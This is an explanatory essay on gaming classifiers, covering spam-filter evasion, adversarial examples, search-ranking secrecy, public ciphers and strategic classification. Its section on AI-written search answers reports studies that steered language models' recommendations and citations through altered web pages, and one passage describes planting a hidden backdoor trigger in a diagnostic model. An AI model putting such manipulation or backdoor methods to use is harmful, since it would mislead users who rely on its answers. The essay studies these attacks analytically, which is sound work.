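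Naive Bayes, the most popular method in the early 2000s, sets each word's weight by counting. If a word appears in 8 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate email, its weight is roughly the logarithm of 8, or 2.1. A word with the reverse frequencies gets about −2.1, so a message containing both words scores the same as one containing neither. A spammer may be unable to omit the product's name, but can always add words from ordinary correspondence.

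### The early studies of evasion

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows all its weights. They tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

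The researchers then built a filter that checks which original messages a spammer could have turned into the one it received. It missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, and it blocked at most one legitimate message. These results generously assume that the filter's designers know how difficult each change is for the spammer and expect the best possible attack, while the spammer doesn't know that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds with added words, the two sides kept changing strategy. The filter came to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and the filter then treated them as signs of legitimate email again.

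Real spammers seldom know a filter's weights, but Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* that sending test messages to a linear filter is enough to find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. On real spam, more than half of their disguises changed at most 17 per cent more words than the minimum, so hiding the weights would have given limited protection.

Lowd and Meek also estimated, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. They set both filters to block 10 per cent of legitimate email by mistake, a high rate that partly reflects errors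 in the labels.

| What the spammer can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Send no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already used them so much that they had become signs of spam. Adding common English words helped, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited the study as evidence that adding random or common words did not work against naive Bayes. That is a fair summary of those two methods, but the 112 words in the table came from a better-chosen list that was also guessed without access to the filter.

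The maximum-entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it was easier to fool once a spammer could test it. It relied on very large weights for some words, so adding any one of them to a message could greatly help spam get through.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear model can also fail when no single input matters much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a short calculation. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 dots in a picture, and its weights have an average size of 0.1. Someone changes every input by 0.05, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change moves the score by only 0.005 on average, but they all push in the same direction, so together they move it by

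1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5

In logistic regression, a common linear model that converts scores into probabilities, a shift of 5 in the score can change the predicted probability from 92 per cent to 8 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.1, they would typically move the score by only about 0.16.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they shifted the brightness of each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, although people can still read digits altered this much.

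This model's weights can be shown in a single picture, and so can the most damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a person looking at that change would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. The weakness lies in the sum of the weights, so each weight may look sensible on its own. Adding the weights up reveals the weakness, but reading them one by one is a poor way to find it.

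They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, since much of their behaviour is close to linear. That part of the argument is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test on deep networks in which the damaging directions were unusually non-linear. The calculation is exact only for linear models.

### What a defender can calculate

Anyone who has the weights of a linear model can work out the worst case before an attacker does. If each input can change by at most ε, the score can move by at most

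ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

where the vertical bars mean the size of a weight without its sign. If a spammer can only add words, and at most k of them, the limit is the sum of the k most negative weights.

The Hotmail study's figures can be used to estimate this second limit roughly. On its scale, adding words whose weights total −1 gets the median blocked message through. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.133, so a spammer needed at least eight words. In the maximum-entropy filter it was −0.635, so a spammer needed at least two. A defender with the full list of weights could calculate the exact minimum for every message, which nobody can do for an unreadable filter simply by watching what it blocks.

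How far an attacker can move a filter's score depends on what kind of changes the attacker can make. If one filter has 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and another has ten weights of size 2, changing every input by 0.05 moves the first filter's score by up to 5 and the second's by up to 1. Adding or removing three words moves the first score by at most 0.3 and the second by up to 6. Neither filter is safer in general, so the defender has to decide which kind of manipulation to guard against before the calculation is useful.

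### What a tighter limit costs

Smaller weights lower the limit, but shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't help, because the scores of unaltered messages shrink just as much. Training has to reduce some weights relative to others, which gives up some of the evidence. Lowd and Meek retrained their maximum-entropy filter to favour smaller weights. Spammers then needed 60 to 100 per cent more words to fool it, though it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that favouring small weights more strongly would make the filter less accurate on ordinary email, but they did not measure by how much.

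Another approach is to train a model directly on the worst case. For logistic regression this needs only the formula above, but Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a model already too simple for its data will just fit it worse. They also pointed out that a neural network can keep its score constant around each training example and still give different examples different answers, which a linear model cannot do. When they trained a neural network on altered digits, its error rate fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent on such digits and from 1.14 to 0.78 per cent on ordinary ones, so resistance to attack does not always reduce accuracy. However, the improved resistance was a test result for one kind of attack, without the exact limit on an attack's effect that can be calculated for a linear model.

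Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how much accuracy a concept bottleneck model loses when it is trained to be harder to fool. In these models, a neural network first scores features that people can name, such as "curved beak", and a final layer, usually linear, chooses an answer from those scores. When the final layer is linear, a formula gives the smallest change in the scores that would alter the answer. On pictures of 15 bird species, this change was 0.46. After Sridhar trained the model to make it larger, it rose to over 4,200, and accuracy fell by about 2.2 per cent.

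The figure of 4,200 is hard to accept because the model has 312 feature scores, each between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than about 17.7 apart. If a correctly classified bird were further than 17.7 from any other answer, the final layer would name the same species for every possible picture. The 2.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how much is lost by adding real protection.

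The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 99.9 per cent, but after they retrained both filters on examples that included altered messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. Retraining works only if the defender learns faster than the spammer. It also gives the spammer another way to attack, because a filter trained on incoming email is trained partly on messages that spammers send. Blaine Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter unusable.

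Retraining also protects mainly against tricks that resemble those in the training examples. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found that training filters on altered text messages protected them well against similar alterations, but much less against a different kind, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters. Every phone app, online service and downloadable model they tested could be manipulated.

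### The case for interpretable models

None of this refutes the usual argument for readable models, which is about whether explanations are faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and other institutions should use models that people can understand directly. The common alternative is to keep an unreadable model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objected that the second model can't be completely faithful to the first, since otherwise it could replace it. If its explanations are right 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell which ones are wrong.

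Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county, and a defendant could check it in a minute.

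Rudin also rejected the belief that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The researchers gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. For images, she conceded that deep learning brings large gains and that interpretability is harder to define.

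These are arguments that people can audit and correct such models, not that nobody can fool them. To the argument that companies should keep models secret to prevent gaming, Rudin replied that a system that can be gamed was probably badly designed, and that people trying to game a good one would end up really improving. Raising a credit score, for example, should require becoming a better borrower.

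This is a reasonable aim when a model measures things that matter in themselves. A spam filter that counts words can't meet that aim, because adding friendly words to an advertisement doesn't make anyone want it more. Links have the same problem, since buying them doesn't improve a page. In both cases the designers used a proxy that people can change without changing what it stands for, and publishing the weights doesn't fix this.

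Readability in Rudin's sense also requires more than access to every number. She noted that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and often recommended models with few terms. An engineer could look up any weight in the Hotmail filters, but they had almost 290,000 features, far too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

### Are readable models harder to fool?

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) compared how well two models detect phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. One was logistic regression, and the other was DistilBERT, a neural language model whose weights nobody can read the way they can read those of logistic regression. They trained and tested the models on 82,255 emails, then tried both on 275 emails with altered wording.

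| | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary emails | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| Accuracy on altered emails | 64.00% | 63.64% |
| Altered phishing emails missed | 21 of 163 | 15 of 163 |
| Altered legitimate emails wrongly flagged | 78 of 112 | 85 of 112 |

The two models' accuracy on altered emails differs by a single email. Both results are close to the 59 per cent that a model would score by labelling every email as phishing. Most of the errors were false alarms, which are of little use to a phisher, so the fall to 64 per cent makes evasion look easier than it was. The altered emails came from an earlier study and did not target either model. The experiment suggests that readability gave no protection against general-purpose rewording, but it cannot show what would happen if an attacker had studied the weights.

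Unreadable filters also differ in how well they withstand attack. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that several types of neural filter all did well on unaltered email, but attacks reduced their accuracy by different amounts.

The best evidence in favour of interpretable models comes from music. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested models that predict the emotions listeners hear in film soundtracks. The interpretable model first estimates seven qualities that musicians can judge, such as dissonance and rhythmic stability, and then combines them with linear weights. Small changes to the sound damaged its predictions much less than those of two opaque models, and it was about as robust as models trained to resist such changes. One of the opaque models had the same structure but no training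 on the seven qualities, so the structure alone does not explain the result.

The interpretable model was somewhat less accurate on unaltered music. Its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the opaque models. Its training data also included musicians' ratings of 5,000 clips, while the opaque models were trained only on the soundtrack collection of 360. The extra data may account for some of its robustness. Hoedt and colleagues also acknowledged that they had tested only one interpretable model on one task.

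Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found a different weakness in models that explain an answer by showing similar parts of stored example pictures. They replaced the stored examples in a bird classifier with pieces of car photographs. It still identified birds with 85 per cent accuracy, but explained its answers by the birds' resemblance to cars. In a model for diagnosing skin lesions, they planted a hidden trigger that changed the diagnosis and left the explanation looking normal. These attacks require access to the model or its training, so they are sabotage rather than gaming. They worked because an unreadable neural network still determined which pictures counted as similar, and people could read only the last step. A linear email filter has no such hidden part, because its weights are the whole calculation.

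## Secret search signals and AI-written answers: gaming systems nobody can read

Spammers have fooled email filters without knowing the weights, which counts against the idea that site owners gamed PageRank because Page and Brin had published the formula. Secrecy might still protect a search engine better than an email filter. A spammer can test an email filter thousands of times and see at once what gets through, but a search engine has to find and process a changed page before its ranking moves.

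### The case for secrecy

People buy links to improve their rankings only once they know that links affect rankings, and the 1998 papers made that public. Paul Haahr, a veteran Google search engineer, made the argument more generally in April 2021, in tweets that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted. He wrote that Google at first treated links simply as evidence of relevance and authority, but once people know that a search engine uses links, they have a reason to create links solely for search engines. He expected this to happen with "any signal that becomes understood by an optimization community". In his view, site owners' intentions hardly matter, because the behaviour spreads if search engines reward it.

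Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, said in an affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" because a spam signal loses its value once outsiders know about it (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026). She gave the example of spammers who buy or hack legitimate websites and fill them with spam. If they could see Google's spam scores, they could pick the sites Google trusts most.

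PageRank's history lends this some support. Link sellers relied on the scores the Google Toolbar displayed, because they could not have used the equation alone to work out what a link was worth.

But Haahr's argument requires only that people know links count, and they could have learned that by looking at which sites ranked well. He also thought the damage would be worse the more a signal's assumed meaning differed from how people produce it. For example, a link is supposed to show a good reputation, even though it may have been bought. That gap exists whether or not anyone publishes the formula. Search engines before Google kept their methods largely secret, and spammers still fooled them.

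### What the leak and the antitrust case revealed

Google's live ranking system is a better test of secrecy than PageRank, because Google never published most of it. In March 2024, an automated tool at Google put internal documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub by mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Google's search secrets are accidentally leaked* (2024). Google tried to correct the mistake on 7 May, but it was too late to contain the leak. Rand Fishkin of the marketing firm SparkToro had received an email about the documents on 5 May, and he and Michael King of the agency iPullRank published their findings at the end of the month.

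Search specialists quoted by Search Engine Roundtable counted about 14,000 ranking features in the documents, including one called "siteAuthority". Rappler reported that the documents also suggested Google might use clicks and data from its Chrome browser, which its representatives had said did not affect rankings. But iPullRank's *Secrets from the Algorithm* cautioned that the documents gave no scoring functions, so readers could see the features' names but not how much each one counted. Some of the features were no longer in use.

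An exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google revealed more about how the parts of its ranking system fit together. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records a conversation between Kim and Google's expert witness. Kim described three basic signals: the links pointing to a page, the words on it, and how long searchers stayed there before returning to the results. Engineers combine these into a score for how well the page fits the search. A separate score measures the page's quality and mostly stays the same across searches.

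Kim said that engineers had crafted almost every signal by hand, by looking at the data, fitting a curve and choosing a threshold. Google works this way so that its staff know what to fix when something breaks. He considered this a big advantage over Microsoft, whose machine-learned systems he thought were harder to repair. The main exceptions were two systems based on language models, and Google had built another system that tries to split such a model's output into parts engineers can follow. So Google's engineers could understand most of a ranking system that was closed to everyone else.

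Google's understanding of its signals did not prevent gaming. Kim recalled that around 2008, content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and producing thousands of articles on each topic. This caused Google "a huge problem", so Kim started a team to measure page quality. Knowing how the signals worked helped Google repair them afterwards.

Kim also described today's PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds into the quality score. This sounds like PageRank with a trusted set, as in TrustRank, although the notes give no formula. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted his description in its remedies ruling, alongside the traditional description of PageRank. If Kim's account is right, Google has moved away from the uniform version that link farms exploit.

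The notes warrant some caution because Google's lawyers took part in the call, and the company was trying to show that competitors could easily copy its signals if they got its data. Kim said that the 2024 leak did not reveal the curves and thresholds, but that Google's data on searches and clicks probably would.

### Reputation for rent before the leak

Sites had been exploiting at least one secret signal for years by then. Google explains in *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to the British competition regulator, that it measures a whole site's reputation and applies it to every page there, including new ones. The same article therefore ranks higher on a respected newspaper's site than on an unknown one. Newspapers could make money from this by hosting other firms' coupon pages, the practice Google banned in March 2024.

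They found this out without the leaked documents. Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, complained about the practice in 2019 and compared it to buying links. In August 2023, a co-founder of the Savings Group, which supplies coupon pages to publishers, said publicly that such pages "quickly start to rank highly" because of the publisher's "domain authority". Google had received more than 1,000 complaints before its ban. It announced the ban in the same month that the documents appeared on GitHub, about two months before anyone publicised them.

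Google wrote the submission to defend a policy that had cost publishers money, so it had reason to stress the harm, and the number of complaints does not show how many search results were affected. Still, a firm that builds a business on a signal has plainly learned enough about it to exploit it. The Savings Group didn't need to know the signal's exact weight, because it could see where its pages ranked. This evidence concerns site reputation and does not show whether anyone had successfully faked the clicks that Google counts.

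### Steering answers that language models write

Google's engineers could at least read most of their own signals. When a language model writes the answer to a search, nobody has a readable rule that explains why the answer favors one source or product over another. If unreadability prevented gaming, these systems would be hard to manipulate.

An AI search engine typically decides whether to search the web, retrieves some pages, ranks them and passes the top few to a model, which writes an answer and cites some of them. Site owners can see the answer, but usually not the pages that the engine retrieved and left out. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of attempts to influence this process, often by changing the text of a web page.

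In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the experiment that gave the field its name. They took 10,000 queries, gave a model the top five Google results for each, and altered one of the five. Unaltered, that page normally supplied 19.3 per cent of the answer, counting earlier passages more heavily. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent, while stuffing it with keywords lowered the share to 17.7 per cent. The shares always added up to 100 per cent, so a gain for one page meant a loss for others. When pages cited more sources, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115 per cent and the first-ranked page's fell by 30 per cent.

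Researchers have also succeeded in manipulating commercial systems. Martinez considers a 2025 study by Nestaas and colleagues the strongest published demonstration. They used pages they controlled to promote a fictitious camera, and the model's recommendation rate for it rose from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. In some of their other tests, a model chose a particular plugin up to 7.2 times as often as before. Pfrommer and colleagues had earlier moved a target up about three places in a commercial model's ranking, but they bypassed the search stage by supplying the web addresses themselves. The companies have since changed these products.

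These successes show that people can steer a model without understanding it, but not that doing so is easy. Puerto and colleagues (2025) tested popular methods on about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. Of 54 combinations of method and subject area, only three significantly improved a page's position, and none did so for question answering. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same method. Bagga and colleagues tested fifteen common techniques in online shopping and found that ten had no effect or did harm, while instructions refined through systematic trial and error did better.

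Most tests also leave out the search stage. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that they keep the altered page in front of the model without checking whether a search engine would still retrieve it. A page's chance of being cited is a product of three probabilities:

chance of citation = chance that the engine searches × chance that it passes the page to the model × chance that the model cites the page

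Suppose the engine always searches, passes the page to the model half the time, and cites it in 20 per cent of those cases. The page then has a 10 per cent chance of being cited. A rewrite that raises the citation rate among pages passed to the model from 20 to 28 per cent looks like a 40 per cent improvement. But if the new wording also reduces the page's chance of reaching the model from 50 to 30 per cent, its overall chance of being cited falls to 8.4 per cent.

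*SAGEO Arena* tested the whole process, from search ranking to citation, on 171,003 documents. According to Martinez, rewriting only the main text made pages about 9 per cent less likely to reach the top 20 search results, 16 per cent less likely to reach the top ten after a second ranking, and 6 per cent less likely to be cited.

A page's position among the retrieved documents matters more than most rewriting. In 252,000 trials on six models, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) found that relevance to the question and position in the list most influenced which source a model cited first. A site owner may therefore do better by working on the search stage, where the older incentives to manipulate rankings apply again. But ordinary search rankings are an imperfect guide to that stage. In one audit of Google's AI-written summaries, 53 per cent of the cited domains were missing from the top ten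 ordinary results for the same search.

Models also rely on a proxy of their own, and a page can satisfy it while being wrong. Wan and colleagues found that when sources disagreed, models strongly favoured text that directly addressed the question, often giving this more weight than signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references.

Randomness makes it harder for site owners to learn what works. Schulte and colleagues asked four engines the same questions over 45 days. The sources cited from one day to the next had an overlap of only about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical lists. In their setup, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8 per cent of attempts. They suggested repeating each question seven or eight times, so testing a small change takes many queries.

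Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied a website whose owner had revised some pages to attract visitors from AI systems. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold across the site, but visits to unrevised pages had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. The researchers estimated that the revisions multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.31 to 2.54. A more cautious check gave a p-value of 0.16, too high to rule out chance. The revisions were ordinary optimization, with no sign that they deceived anyone.

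Deliberate manipulation had attracted security specialists' attention by early 2026. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) cites a February post on Microsoft's security blog about "AI recommendation poisoning". The controlled experiments remain the best evidence of how large the effects can be.

### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

Strategic classification, a model from economics and computer science, helps explain when secrecy works. In the model, a firm sorts people into two groups, such as borrowers to approve and borrowers to refuse. People can spend money or effort to change their measured features, and they do so if a better decision is worth more to them than what they spend. In the standard version, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, everyone knows the rule, and the firm chooses it with people's reactions in mind.

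A hypothetical bank has 100 loan applicants, one at each true credit score from 0 to 99. Only those with a true score of 50 or more will repay. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower, for example by opening extra credit cards, and will do so if it seems likely to get them the loan. If the bank announces a threshold of 50, the ten applicants with scores from 40 to 49 raise their scores and get loans they will not repay.

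The bank can avoid this by announcing a threshold of 60, which applicants can reach only if they start at 50 or above. The bank now makes no mistakes, although ten good borrowers have to go to some trouble to raise their scores.

If the bank hides the threshold, applicants guess it from what happened to their friends. Suppose they guess 57 when it is 60. Applicants with scores from 50 to 56 raise them to 57 and fall short. Those with scores from 57 to 59 think they qualify, so they do nothing. The bank refuses all ten, though the applicants' guess was wrong about only three scores. The table shows how many of the 100 decisions the bank gets wrong in each case.

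| Bank's threshold | Applicants know it | Applicants guess 3 points too low | Applicants guess 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, ignoring gaming | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 60, allowing for gaming | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Secrecy helps a bank that ignored gaming, because some bad borrowers misjudge what it rewards, but hurts a bank that had already allowed for gaming, because the good borrowers misjudge it too.

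Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the increase in the firm's error rate the price of opacity, and proved a condition under which it must be positive. Let e be the firm's error rate when everyone knows the rule, and let s be the share of people who get a different decision when they have to guess. The firm was wrong about at most a share e of the people to begin with, so guessing can correct at most that many decisions. The remaining changes, at least s − e, turn right decisions into wrong ones. The error rate therefore rises by at least

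(s − e) − e = s − 2e

and secrecy must do harm if s is greater than 2e. With a threshold of 60 and a guess of 57, s is 10 per cent and e is zero, so the error rate has to rise. With a threshold of 50 and a guess of 47, both are 10 per cent. The condition fails, and in this case secrecy happens to help. Ghalme and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the price can be negative.

Secrecy may still do harm when people can guess the rule fairly accurately, because those who change their features tend to stop right at the threshold they believe in. In a simulation with one normally distributed feature, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few past decisions. With about 100 decisions to learn from, people could predict the rule almost perfectly, but secrecy still raised the error rate by about 30 points.

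The researchers also used 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, with six features that borrowers could plausibly change. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When borrowers had little information, about half of the good borrowers who would have got a loan under an open rule were refused. People with few contacts on the site had less to learn from, so they were more likely to lose out. The loan records are real, but the researchers simulated the gaming by assuming that borrowers behave according to their model.

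The result applies to a firm that has found a rule that works well even when everyone knows it, so it does not show that Google should publish its signals. The bank could find such a rule because good borrowers started closer to the threshold than bad ones could get. A search engine that counts links has no such advantage, since a casino site may be able to buy more links than a good hobby site will ever earn. For a signal like that, Google is like the bank with a threshold of 50, and keeping people unsure of the rule can reduce its mistakes.

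### What secrecy buys

Secrecy makes manipulators spend time and money finding out what works. In the Hotmail study, for instance, spammers who could not test a filter had to add several times as many words as those who could test it extensively. Site owners trying to influence AI-written answers have to repeat their measurements, and many of the techniques sold to them don't work. If Google changes its signals faster than site owners can work them out, the delay may be quite valuable.

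The delay ends when enough people compare results. Hardt and colleagues warned in 2016 that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, and volunteers in Germany later pooled their personal data to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. A leak can end the delay sooner, which is why cryptographers assume that an attacker already knows how a cipher works (Kerckhoffs's principle). Secrecy also doesn't make a bought link or a rented page a better sign of quality, or remove the profit from a high position. And it keeps honest outsiders from checking what a company says about its own system, such as Google's denials about Chrome data.

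Reid's prediction may soon get a direct test. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to give qualified competitors a single snapshot of data about the pages in its index, including their spam scores. Google can keep its quality and popularity signals secret. In May 2026 the judge declined to suspend the order during Google's appeal, because any sharing was still months away and nobody had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December. If spammers get the scores, the data will become less useful as Google rescores pages, because the snapshot covers only one day.

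## Public ciphers: understood by everyone and still secure

Google hides most of its ranking signals, and spammers game them anyway. Ciphers, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, can be secure even when their design is public. Anyone can read the full specification of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and criminals and intelligence agencies would gain a great deal by breaking it. Nobody has published a practical way to do so in the 25 years since it became a US standard.

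### Kerckhoffs's principle

In his 1883 essay on army ciphers, *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a cipher stay safe even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key remained secret. An army can't hide a method that hundreds of clerks use, and replacing it means retraining them all. A key is short, and the clerks can change it the day they lose it.

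The smallest version of AES uses a key of 128 random bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. Knowing how AES works does not reduce the number of keys an attacker has to try, and a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

### How AES was chosen

AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s whose designers had kept some of their reasons for the design secret. DES keys were also too short, at 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that found one in 56 hours.

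The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had by then invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor. It accepted 15 designs in 1998 and published them all. For the next two years the competing teams attacked one another's ciphers in public. Cryptographers found weaknesses in one design, Magenta, immediately after it was presented at the first conference. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It judged that another finalist, Serpent, had a larger safety margin, but Rijndael was faster.

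AES scrambles each block of data in ten or more rounds, and researchers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on seven of the ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The older work it builds on assumes that the attacker can obtain encryptions of 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of their choice, so the attack remains impractical. A 2011 attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

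None of this proves that AES is hard to break. The evidence comes from the many capable people who have tried to break it, knowing its complete design, and have published how far they got.

### How a security proof works

AES on its own turns one block of 128 bits into another. To encrypt longer messages, programmers use it inside a larger method, and cryptographers can prove things about that method. They start by defining a game between an attacker and a referee:

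1. The referee picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker chooses messages, asks the referee to encrypt them, and sees the results.
3. The attacker hands over two new messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly will be right half the time. The method is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better. This test is strict enough to rule out any method that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because an attacker who is allowed to resubmit old messages in step 3 can win every time by comparing the results. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced definitions of this kind in 1982.

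Counter mode, a common method, uses AES to encrypt a series of numbers that never repeat, then combines the results with the message to mask it. To prove this secure, a cryptographer assumes that some attacker can win the game, say by guessing correctly 60 per cent of the time, and shows how to use that attacker to build an attack on AES itself.

A sealed box either runs AES with an unknown key or returns a fresh random block for each number. The cryptographer referees the game, using the box to mask the messages. If the blocks are random, the masked message contains no information about the original, so the attacker is right half the time. If the box runs AES, the attacker is right 60 per cent of the time. After a few hundred games, the cryptographer could tell from this difference what was in the box. But specialists have looked for a practical way to tell AES from random blocks since the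 1990s without finding one, so such an attacker probably doesn't exist.

Cryptographers call this argument a reduction. It shows that counter mode is about as safe as AES, so they can focus on one well-studied problem, the security of AES, instead of every trick an attacker might think of. A security proof assumes an opponent from the start. PageRank's early theorems were just as rigorous, but they described a random surfer with no goal.

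A reduction gives no more assurance than its starting assumption. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, gives an example from lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for one such problem, ring-LWE, on the assumption that certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard. Bernstein, who has helped design competing systems, argues that researchers have since attacked ideal lattices so successfully that no expert would now recommend relying on them. This doesn't mean that anyone has broken ring-LWE, but if he is right, the proof is much less reassuring, even though it is still correct.

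### An attack from outside the game

The attacker in the game sees encrypted messages but cannot measure how long operations take. In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer used such timings to recover a complete AES key from the disk encryption in Linux, with an ordinary program running on the same computer.

AES software at that time looked up values in tables, and the key helped determine which entries it read. Processors keep recently used data in a fast cache, so the spying program could work out which entries AES had just used by timing its own access to memory. It needed 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of calculation. The attack did not exploit any flaw in the mathematics of AES. Chip makers later added instructions that run AES without these tables. Some theorists now include leaks of this kind in their security games, but they can include only the ones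 they have thought of.

The game also doesn't cover programmers' mistakes. Before its work on AES, Mythos found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, which Anthropic attributes to errors in the code rather than in the algorithms.

### The lattice results of November 2026

AES works only if both sides already share a key. Strangers on the internet usually agree on one using public-key cryptography, but a large quantum computer could break its older forms, RSA and elliptic curves. NIST therefore began another open selection in 2016 and published three replacement standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make the calculations more efficient.

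These public contests have exposed weak designs before people relied on them. One candidate, SIKE, fell to an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Another, a signature scheme called HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when Mythos found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to find a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found it particularly worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, in the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public, although they had seen the attack in June.

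On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are already in use. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than any earlier method, but only when the problems are extremely large. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

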